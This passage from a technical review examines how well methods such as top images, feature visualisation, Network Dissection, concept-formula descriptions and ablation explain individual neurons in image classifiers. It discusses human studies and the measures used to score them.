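The experiment therefore shows that coherent top images are weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, and that any such claim needs a comparison with random mixtures. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no scores, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate difference in how easy neurons and random mixtures are to interpret. The toy network also shows that even when a layer has a neuron for each feature, every mixture can have coherent top images.

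Later work did find a difference. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons. Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP, though both judgments are informal. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites more systematic evidence that single neurons match labelled concepts more closely than random directions do. Rotation experiments by Kapoor and colleagues also found that the neurons of convolutional networks were somewhat special axes.

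### Testing whether people understand a neuron

An experimenter can test whether the images help a person predict what the neuron will do, rather than whether they look coherent. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on neurons in the middle of a network, using channels of Inception V1. One side of the screen showed images that activated a channel strongly, and the other showed images that activated it weakly. In the center were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to choose the one that activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

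In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when shown synthesised images. With ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they reached 92 per cent and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without examples they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable than on random ones.

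The advantage of photographs may seem unfair, since the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network handles photographs. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict ordinary behaviour, but a weaker one if the aim is to separate stripes from what accompanies them, because the test hardly required participants to do that. A participant who has seen nine zebras and must choose between another zebra and a truck will be right whether the channel responds to stripes, black-and-white coats or savanna.

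Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that comes closer to this distinction. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of the same network and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For a channel that responds to a dog's eyes, they would have to know that covering the eyes lowers the activation more than covering another part of the face.

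Fifty crowd workers took each version of the test. Without any examples they scored 60 per cent, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object usually matters more. Synthesised images raised this to 67 per cent. The result was almost the same with photographs, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Two of the researchers also took the test and performed about as well as the crowd workers.

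| Task | Synthesised examples | Photographs as examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | close to 50% |
| The same, second experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | |
| The same, second experiment, one strong example | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67 ± 4% | about 66 to 67% | 60 ± 3% |

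The examples improved the score on the last task by only about seven percentage points. People are apparently much better at recognizing pictures similar to those a neuron responds to most strongly than at telling which part of a picture the neuron depends on. An explanation in terms of stripes and necks requires knowing that part, such as the zebra's coat rather than the rest of the animal.

Both experiments used a network from 2014. Networks that are larger or trained on more data might be easier to understand, because with more neurons they have less need to combine several features in one, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by running the two-photograph task on nine networks. The networks ranged from the old Inception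 V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons.

With photographs as examples, every network scored about 80 per cent. Neither network size nor training set size made a practical difference, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than Inception V1. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues used them. They made none for the vision transformers because researchers had not agreed on a method. Synthesised images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, which fits the idea that such a network leaves less room for meaningless noise.

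The 80 per cent is an upper limit, because the test pictures came from the two extremes of each neuron's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used pictures with less extreme activations, the scores fell sharply.

Tests with people are too slow and expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to a person. The program chooses the test picture that more closely resembles the strong examples, and its scores agreed well with the human ones. They applied it to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have neurons that were harder to interpret. Larger networks are usually more accurate, so this result gives no more support than the earlier one to the hope that scale makes neurons clearer.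 The automated score has the same limitation as the human test, since matching similar pictures doesn't require correctly naming what they share.

### When synthesised images mislead

In these tests, synthesised images were informative but less so than photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthesised images can also be completely wrong. They altered a trained Inception V1 so that a neuron's synthesised image was unrelated to what the neuron does when the network processes photographs.

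Their method relies on the fact that a synthesised image never looks like a photograph, from the initial noise to the finished picture. Let F be the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers and D that of one that responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small detector E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, and combined the three into a new neuron

A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

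where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthesised image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The new neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who synthesises an image for it gets a donut. By repeating the trick across the last layer, they could give every class the picture of another class, or make neurons produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because the detector was right 99.5 per cent of the time.

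A second method needs no detector. Synthesised images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 neurons nearly the same synthesised image without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network that nobody has sabotaged, Inception V1, processes synthesised images differently from photographs. They used the class neurons in its last layer, because we know what each of those should respond to. If the image synthesised for "cat" contains the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity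 between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have the wrong colors and textures and still show a cat. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, where paws and whiskers should have produced a resemblance. The check covered only class neurons, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch is for a neuron in the middle of the network, such as a possible stripe neuron.

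Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no way of reading these images can be reliable for every network. You can't tell much about a function's values elsewhere from where it is highest and lowest. For example, before the ReLU, the three-input neuron's highest value is 1.35, for the inputs 1, 0, 1, and its lowest is −0.02, for 0, 1, 0. A neuron with its first and third weights exchanged has the same highest and lowest points, with the same values, so someone who had only the two extreme images couldn't tell the neurons apart. Yet for the inputs 1, 0, 0, the original gives 0.34, closer to its minimum, and the other gives 1.01, closer to its maximum.

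Although the proof rules out a guarantee, the 82 per cent in the first human test suggests that the images are still informative for many neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form ideas about a neuron, not to confirm those ideas, and always looking at photographs as well. They add that even this combination may fail, because other researchers have shown that a network can be altered to change a neuron's top photographs too.

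### The rest of the range

Top photographs and synthesised images both show what activates a neuron most strongly. Strong activations are far less common than medium ones, so a name based on the top images describes only a small part of the neuron's activity. Goh and colleagues examined the full range of activations for a few CLIP neurons. They divided the range into equal intervals, collected pictures from each, and had a person sort the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron.

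Researchers sorted about 650 pictures for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. When the neuron's activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90 per cent of the pictures were related to him. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The label "Donald Trump" still describes these weaker responses reasonably well, since the neuron responds less as pictures become less closely related to him.

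A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations were much more common, and in those it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity gives weak evidence of a region in any picture of people, while a flag gives strong evidence but seldom appears. Someone who saw only the top images would call this a neuron for national symbols and miss what it usually responds to. A neuron whose top photographs all show zebras could likewise be moderately active for fences, window blinds and striped shirts.

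A survey of pictures across the neuron's whole range of activations shows how often a given activation comes with stripes, but it is poor at showing how often the neuron stays inactive when stripes are present, because those pictures are hard to find among the huge number with activations near zero. To find them, a researcher has to start from pictures in which people have already marked the stripes.

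## Matching neurons to named parts and textures

If people have marked the stripes in a large set of photographs, a computer can compare those marks with a map of where a neuron responds. It can count as mistakes both responses where there are no stripes and stripes where the neuron is inactive. It can then repeat the comparison for every other marked concept and name the neuron after the one that fits best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this procedure for convolutional networks.

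### How Network Dissection names a neuron

The procedure needs pictures with many kinds of labels, so Bau and colleagues combined several labelled datasets into one, called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colors. Most labels mark exact regions. For example, the pixels of a black cat's leg carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole picture.

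For each channel, the computer takes these steps:

1. It runs the network on every picture and records the channel's map of responses.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the responses exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture and marks the region where the response is above the threshold.
4. It compares this region with the region that carries a concept's label, and calculates the intersection over union (IoU).

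The IoU is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The areas of the intersection and union are totals over all pictures that have a label of the same type as the concept, so a texture is scored only on pictures with texture labels. The computer calculates the IoU for every concept and names the neuron after the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

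Suppose there are only three photographs, each divided into 100 squares, and people have marked the squares that show striped fur.

| Photograph | Marked "striped" | Neuron above threshold | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra beside a fence | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Tiger | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Room with window blinds | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 36 | 22 | 8 | 50 |

The IoU for "striped" is 8/50, or 0.16, so this neuron counts as a stripe detector. On the zebra photograph alone it would be 8/24, or 0.33. The tiger lowers the score because the neuron doesn't respond to its stripes, and the blinds lower it because the neuron responds to them although nobody marked them as striped.

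To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 picture patches that most strongly activated each neuron of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They used only neurons for which people had already agreed on a meaning. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the names written by other people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports that workers accepted 75 per cent of that layer's automatic names for parts but only 39 per cent of those for textures. They accepted 96 per cent of the human names for textures. The method was thus much less reliable for textures, the kind of name a stripe neuron needs. For one neuron in an earlier layer, people had written "horizontal lines", but the automatic name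 was "crosswalk".

### The concepts found in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied an updated version of the method to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of responses above the threshold to 1 per cent. They also replaced human labels with the output of a second network trained to outline things in pictures, which gave them 1,825 concepts. In addition, they removed neurons to see which scenes the network could no longer recognise.

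The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Several of these concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one neuron. Two layers earlier, the neurons matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25), so the last layer isn't necessarily the best place to look for a neck neuron. Some of these parts were just halves of objects, because the list of concepts included the top, bottom, left and right halves of every object. The list had no textures, so this version of the method couldn't have found a stripe neuron.

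Training the network to recognise scenes was enough to produce a neuron that responds, at least roughly, to airplanes. The neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although none of the training labels were for objects and photographs of airports don't always show an airplane.

### Rotating the axes

The same procedure can name any direction in activation space, so Bau and colleagues used it to test the 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of neurons are as meaningful as single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, which replaced them with 256 mixtures. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer different concepts than the neurons did, whereas the numbers should have been about equal if nameable concepts lay along most directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

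A rotation changes only the choice of axes, because the next layer can undo it. The loss of matches after rotation is therefore evidence that the neurons are special axes. A random mixture of 256 neurons combines all their concepts, and the region where it responds most strongly usually fits none of them well.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the last layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. Its accuracy was 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without rotation. A network can therefore do its task almost as well without neurons that match named concepts, as the toy network with mixed neurons did.

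The experiment also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, a mixture's top pictures looked just as consistent as a neuron's, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

The comparison is with random directions, so a carefully chosen mixture of neurons might still match stripes better than any single neuron in the layer. The neurons' advantage also depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, clearly reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet but left its accuracy about the same (50.5 per cent, compared with 50.0 without it).

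### Heads, legs and torsos

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) came closest to looking for neck neurons. They used 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of objects. The only animals were birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. They studied an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to locate objects.

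They treated each neuron as a part detector. Each peak in the neuron's activation map produced a box in the photograph, which counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a box around the marked part was at least 0.4. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the detector finds most instances of the part with few false alarms.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also made it easier to find matches between neurons and parts. They trained a separate program to move and resize the boxes for each pairing of a neuron with a part, and used a search algorithm to choose the best combination of neurons for each part. They tested only the area around the right kind of object, in photographs from the network's own training set. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30, the level at which they said a part had emerged.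 The number rises to 71 if false alarms don't count and a combination only has to find half the instances of a part, so many combinations respond to a part but also to many other things.

The table gives some of the results for animals in the last convolutional layer.

| Part | Best single neuron | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Horse leg | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| Horse head | 16.1 | 27.7 |
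| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cow torso | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Cow tail | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 |

The figure of 34 parts is for combinations of neurons. A horse's leg and a cow's head pass the mark of 30 only when several neurons are combined, so fewer than 34 parts had a single neuron that passed. Averaged over all 105 parts, the best neuron scored 19.0 and the best combination 24.2. Without the program that adjusted the boxes, the best neuron scored only 6.1.

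The detailed results list heads, muzzles, ears, torsos, legs, paws and tails, but no necks. Larger parts generally scored higher (correlation 0.7), as did parts that mattered more to the network's recognition of the object (0.65). A giraffe's neck is large and distinctive, so it would probably score higher than a horse's ear, but this is a guess based on other animals.

A second experiment counted the neurons that respond to any part of an object, including parts that PASCAL-Part leaves out. For each of the 256 neurons in the layer and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten pictures that activated the neuron most strongly and judged whether at least seven highlighted the same thing. On average, 7 per cent of the neurons (18 of 256) responded to a part of the object. Another 3 per cent responded to backgrounds such as grass, and 10 per cent to other things, including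 colors, pieces of parts and groups of parts. Most responded to nothing that the annotators could identify. One neuron responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

The neurons that affected the class scores most were easier to name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, about nine neurons per class had an especially large effect, and 40 per cent of those responded to a part. Only 18 per cent responded to nothing identifiable, compared with 78 per cent of all neurons. The average class score was 69.2. Switching off the nine together lowered it by 48.6, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. For horses, the important neurons were mostly on the body, including the legs, and for cats they were mostly on the head.

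About four of the nine most influential neurons correspond to a part that people can name, which gives the single-neuron explanation some support. But the rest don't, and the hundreds of less influential neurons together have a considerable effect.

### "Neck" and "striped" among the matches

Network Dissection matched a neuron to "neck" in a middle layer of an AlexNet trained on both ImageNet and scenes. MIT CSAIL's *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists it as neuron 270, with an IoU of 0.05. Broden merges parts that have the same name, so the neck may belong to a person or to any of several animals. A score this close to the 0.04 cut-off would be weak evidence for a neck detector in any case.

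There are more matches for "striped", one of Broden's 47 textures. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. It labels neuron 143 "striped", with an IoU of 0.06, and other neurons "banded" (0.08) and "lined" (0.12). MIT CSAIL's *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists at least four striped neurons in a network trained on pictures without human labels, the best with an IoU of 0.07, along with ten banded neurons and several lined ones. This fits what Bau and colleagues found more generally, that networks trained without labels have many neurons for textures and few for objects.

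Matching a neuron to "striped" isn't enough to show that it is the zebra classifier's stripe neuron. Broden's texture labels apply to whole pictures, and the score for "striped" leaves out every picture without a texture label. A neuron can therefore get the name by distinguishing striped pictures from dotted and woven ones, even if nobody has checked how it responds to a zebra on grassland. The names "striped", "banded" and "lined" also overlap, so a small difference in score may decide which one a neuron gets. However, the whole-picture labels may also make the scores too low, because a neuron that responds strongly to only part of a striped picture is scored as missing the rest.

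### Are the matches good enough?

Freiesleben finds the numbers behind Network Dissection unimpressive. The best neurons that Bau and colleagues present have an IoU of about 0.3, and they don't explain why a cut-off of 0.04 should be enough. Even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, he says only a small fraction of the neurons pass it and only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching neuron. Many concepts also match several neurons, up to 37 for "airplane". And a match alone doesn't show that the neuron plays the concept's role in the network's decisions.

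The fixed threshold partly explains the low overlaps, because it limits the score for common concepts. A region that covers 0.5 per cent of the total area can't have an IoU above 0.10 with a concept that covers 5 per cent, even if it lies entirely inside it. An IoU of 0.04 is also much higher than chance would give. If a concept covers 1 per cent of the area and a neuron's region is placed at random, the expected IoU is about 0.003. The best of more than a thousand concepts will score somewhat higher by luck, but most of the matches disappeared in the rotation test, which used the same concepts and the same cut-off. Zhou and colleagues add that changing the cut-off changes how many neurons pass in every network, but not how the networks rank.

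Outlining objects is also hard. The network that supplied the outlines in 2020 was trained for exactly that task, and its own IoU on objects averaged only 0.234. Bau and colleagues therefore tested the airplane neuron in another way, by using it to sort ImageNet photographs into airplanes and everything else according to its peak activation. Despite its IoU of 0.09, its balanced accuracy was 85.6 per cent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on other pictures, so guessing gives 50 per cent.)

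This shows that a neuron with a low IoU can still carry a useful signal, but not that the neuron responds almost only to airplanes. Only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are airplanes. If the neuron were right 85.6 per cent of the time both on pictures with airplanes and on pictures without them, then in a set with one photograph per class it would pick out about two airplanes and 144 other things.

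Freiesleben's point about the small number of matches is weaker. The results pages show that 99 of 256 neurons (39 per cent) passed the cut-off in one AlexNet layer and 110 of 384 (29 per cent) in another. There is also no reason to expect a classifier to learn concepts that don't help with its task. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because scenes contain many objects. Bau and colleagues found more matched concepts when they tripled the number of neurons in one layer of AlexNet, but increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Some neurons without a match may respond to something that isn't in Broden. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which isn't on the list, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is too specific for the label "chair".

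The objection that many neurons match the same concept is harder to answer. The combinations of neurons that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found worked because different neurons responded to different appearances of the same part. A zebra classifier might have one neuron for nearby stripes and another for distant stripes, so neither could be singled out as the neuron for stripes in general.

A neuron's name can also depend on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues show one neuron that best matches paintings and another that best matches horses at the usual threshold. When the threshold is lowered to include weaker responses, both best match the color brown.

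### Longer descriptions

A neuron may score low because one word is too simple to describe it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore search for a logical combination of concepts that approximates the neuron's behaviour.

The three photographs show how this can raise the score. The neuron was above the threshold in 22 squares, 8 of them on the zebra, 4 on the fence and 10 on the blinds. Suppose the fence covers 6 squares in all and the blinds 12. The description "striped or fence or blinds" then covers 54 squares, including all 22 where the neuron responds, so its IoU is 22/54, or 0.41, compared with 0.16 for "striped" alone. Adding an exception for the tiger, "(striped and not tiger) or fence or blinds", reduces the area to 38 squares and raises the IoU to 0.58.

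The combination fits better and suggests that the neuron responds to straight parallel bars. Mu and Andreas report that many neurons in image classifiers respond to abstract but coherent concepts, while others are polysemantic. A high IoU doesn't distinguish these cases, because "zebra or fence or blinds" and "zebra or piano or soup" could fit their neurons equally well. Someone still has to judge whether the items belong together. Allowing longer formulas also never lowers the best score on the same pictures, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one beats it. The formula therefore has to be tested on new pictures to show whether the extra terms describe the neuron or only fit the pictures used in the search.

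Logical formulas still describe only whether the neuron is above a threshold. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing the activation itself as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

activation ≈ 0.9 × zebra + 0.4 × fence + 0.3 × blinds

This description predicts an activation of 0.9 for a zebra, 0.4 for a fence alone and 1.3 for a zebra beside a fence. An experimenter can compare its prediction for each new picture with the real activation. The description also covers weak responses as well as strong ones, which matters for neurons like the one that responds to horses and to brown. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the strongest activations, which most methods describe, account for only a very small part of a neuron's effect on the network.

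A weighted sum still depends on a list of concepts. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a description in ordinary language instead. It looks for the phrase that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions where the neuron is active:

log P(phrase given the regions) − log P(phrase)

The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost any picture. Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.3 given the regions and 0.2 in general, while "black and white stripes" has 0.1 and 0.002. MILAN would choose "black and white stripes" even though "an animal" is more probable given the regions, because the stripes phrase is 50 times as probable as usual and "an animal" is only 1.5 times as probable.

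Hernandez and colleagues report that MILAN's descriptions agree well with people's. But people who see only a neuron's active regions can make the same mistakes as MILAN.

### Checking the scores themselves

A score for a description is useful only if bad descriptions get lower scores than good ones. In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng put many existing measures into one mathematical framework and proposed two sanity checks for them. The first randomly removes the concept's label from half of the pictures that have it, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds the label to random pictures until twice as many have it, which makes the description too broad. A good measure should give a clearly lower score in both cases. They found that many common measures fail at least one check.

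For example, in a set of 10,000 photographs, 100 might show stripes, and a neuron might be active for 60 of those and 40 others.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | Random labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the neuron's active pictures that have the label | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Share of labelled pictures that activate the neuron | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
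| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because most pictures have no stripes and don't activate the neuron, so the neuron and the label still agree on almost all of them. Each of the two shares misses one kind of error. Balanced accuracy doesn't detect the removal of half the labels. IoU and correlation fall in both cases, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation.

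IoU passes the checks, so the low scores in Network Dissection at least come from a suitable measure. The balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent for the airplane neuron is less informative, because it might be almost as high if "airplane" were much too narrow a name. When people judge whether a name fits a neuron's top pictures, they are estimating the first measure in the table, which doesn't penalize names that are too broad, so "animal" would pass for a neuron that responds only to zebras. This helps explain why, in the study of object parts, 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts emerged when annotators judged the top ten pictures, but only 34 did by average precision, which counts both misses and false alarms.

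Even a measure that passes both checks can't distinguish stripes from black-and-white coats unless the collection includes animals with only one of the two, such as tigers and pandas.

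## Testing whether the decision depends on the neuron

A neuron can match "striped" on every measure and still have no effect on the classifier's answer. Researchers test whether a classifier uses a neuron by changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the classifier's answers change. They usually ablate the neuron, which means switching it off.

### How ablation works

An ablation experiment on one neuron has four steps:

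1. The experimenter runs the trained network on photographs left out of its training and records its accuracy, overall and for each class.
2. The experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at the same value for every photograph. In a convolutional network, this means fixing the channel's whole map.
3. The network classifies the same photographs again, with its other weights unchanged and no further training.
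4. The fall in accuracy measures how much the network depended on the neuron.

The ban on further training matters because retraining can restore the accuracy of a network that has lost many neurons, as Bau and colleagues note from work on compressing networks. Accuracy changes only when the network picks a different class, so some experimenters record the loss, a measure of error that rises even when the network just becomes less confident in a right answer.

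### Zero, the mean or another value

Fixing a neuron at any value removes the information it carried about the photograph, but the choice of value can still change the result. In the toy network with separate stripe and neck neurons, setting the stripe neuron to zero leaves a zebra photograph tied between the two animals, so the network seems to need that neuron to recognise zebras. The neuron seems unnecessary if it is instead fixed at 0.5, its mean activation over equal numbers of zebra and giraffe photographs. The network then still gives the correct animal a probability of 0.82 on both kinds of photograph, because the neck neuron alone can tell them apart.

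Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two values on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they switched off more channels, the mean did significantly more damage than zero, so they used zero in their other experiments. The difference probably arises because ReLU neurons often output zero, so the later layers received it often in training, whereas the neurons may rarely output their mean.

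Setting a neuron to a value it often took in training can still produce a new combination of activations. Suppose two stripe neurons rose and fell together in every training photograph, and an experimenter sets one to zero while the other is fully active. The later layers were never trained on this combination, so their output may be arbitrary. The fall in accuracy would then overstate how much the network normally relies on the neuron set to zero.

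Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that fixing a neuron's value can harm a network's performance. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing adds false information, so the network treats the input as if it were a different one, or unlike anything in its training data. Spoofing makes the toy network with mixed neurons classify every zebra as a giraffe when h2' is fixed at zero. Fixing h2' at 1, its mean over equal numbers of zebras and giraffes, produces a tie instead.

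To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the network's answers closest to its original ones. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2, a language model, using sentences where the model must supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero and 33 per cent as much as the mean. Most of the damage measured by the two usual methods, zero and the mean, therefore came from spoofing. The shares may differ in image classifiers, where Morcos and colleagues found zero less harmful than the mean.

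The mean also has a limitation that zero doesn't. It removes only the information that varies across the inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out for language models. If every test photograph shows an animal on grassland, a grassland neuron fixed at its mean still signals grassland, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't matter. There is still no standard value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), another study of language models, uses zero but calls it arbitrary, and repeats its main experiments with the mean.

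### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class with the class-selectivity index:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its mean activation over all the other classes. They first averaged each channel's map of responses to get one number per image. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

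Suppose a classifier has the ten animal classes of COCO-Animals, and a neuron's mean activation is 0.8 for zebras and 0.2 over the other nine. Its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.6. A second neuron detects hooves perfectly, with an activation of 0.8 for horses, cows, sheep, zebras and giraffes and 0 for the rest. Whichever of those five is taken as its top class, its mean over the other nine is about 0.36, so its selectivity is only about 0.38. A neuron with a clear meaning can therefore have low selectivity, because selectivity measures how well a neuron singles out one class.

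Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with the resulting increase in loss. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost no guide to importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were again no more important than the others. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) summarises the result for general readers, saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

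The index could have missed neurons that carry a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a neuron's activation carries about which class an image belongs to. They found similar results and concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or synthesising images for them, may be misleading.

They also found that networks that classify new images well depend less on individual neurons. Networks that had memorised images with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as neurons were switched off. Among 200 networks trained on the correct labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Removing any single neuron from a good zebra classifier may therefore have little effect.

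Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, which limits how far their result applies to stripes and necks. A stripe neuron would respond to tigers as well as zebras, and could matter to the network without being very selective for either. Other evidence suggests that some kinds of feature selectivity do matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing neurons with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle did more damage than removing neurons with a weak preference.

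A neuron's selectivity for a feature does not guarantee its importance either. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines a network that reconstructs images rather than classifying them, and identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a kind of grainy noise. Restoring those neurons to the activations they have without speckle did not improve the reconstruction.

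### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. If a network with 1,000 equally common classes could no longer recognise zebras at all, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore repeated the removal experiments and measured accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

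In the AlexNet trained on Places, one neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. The loss for youth hostels accounts for only about 0.06 points of the overall fall, because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs.

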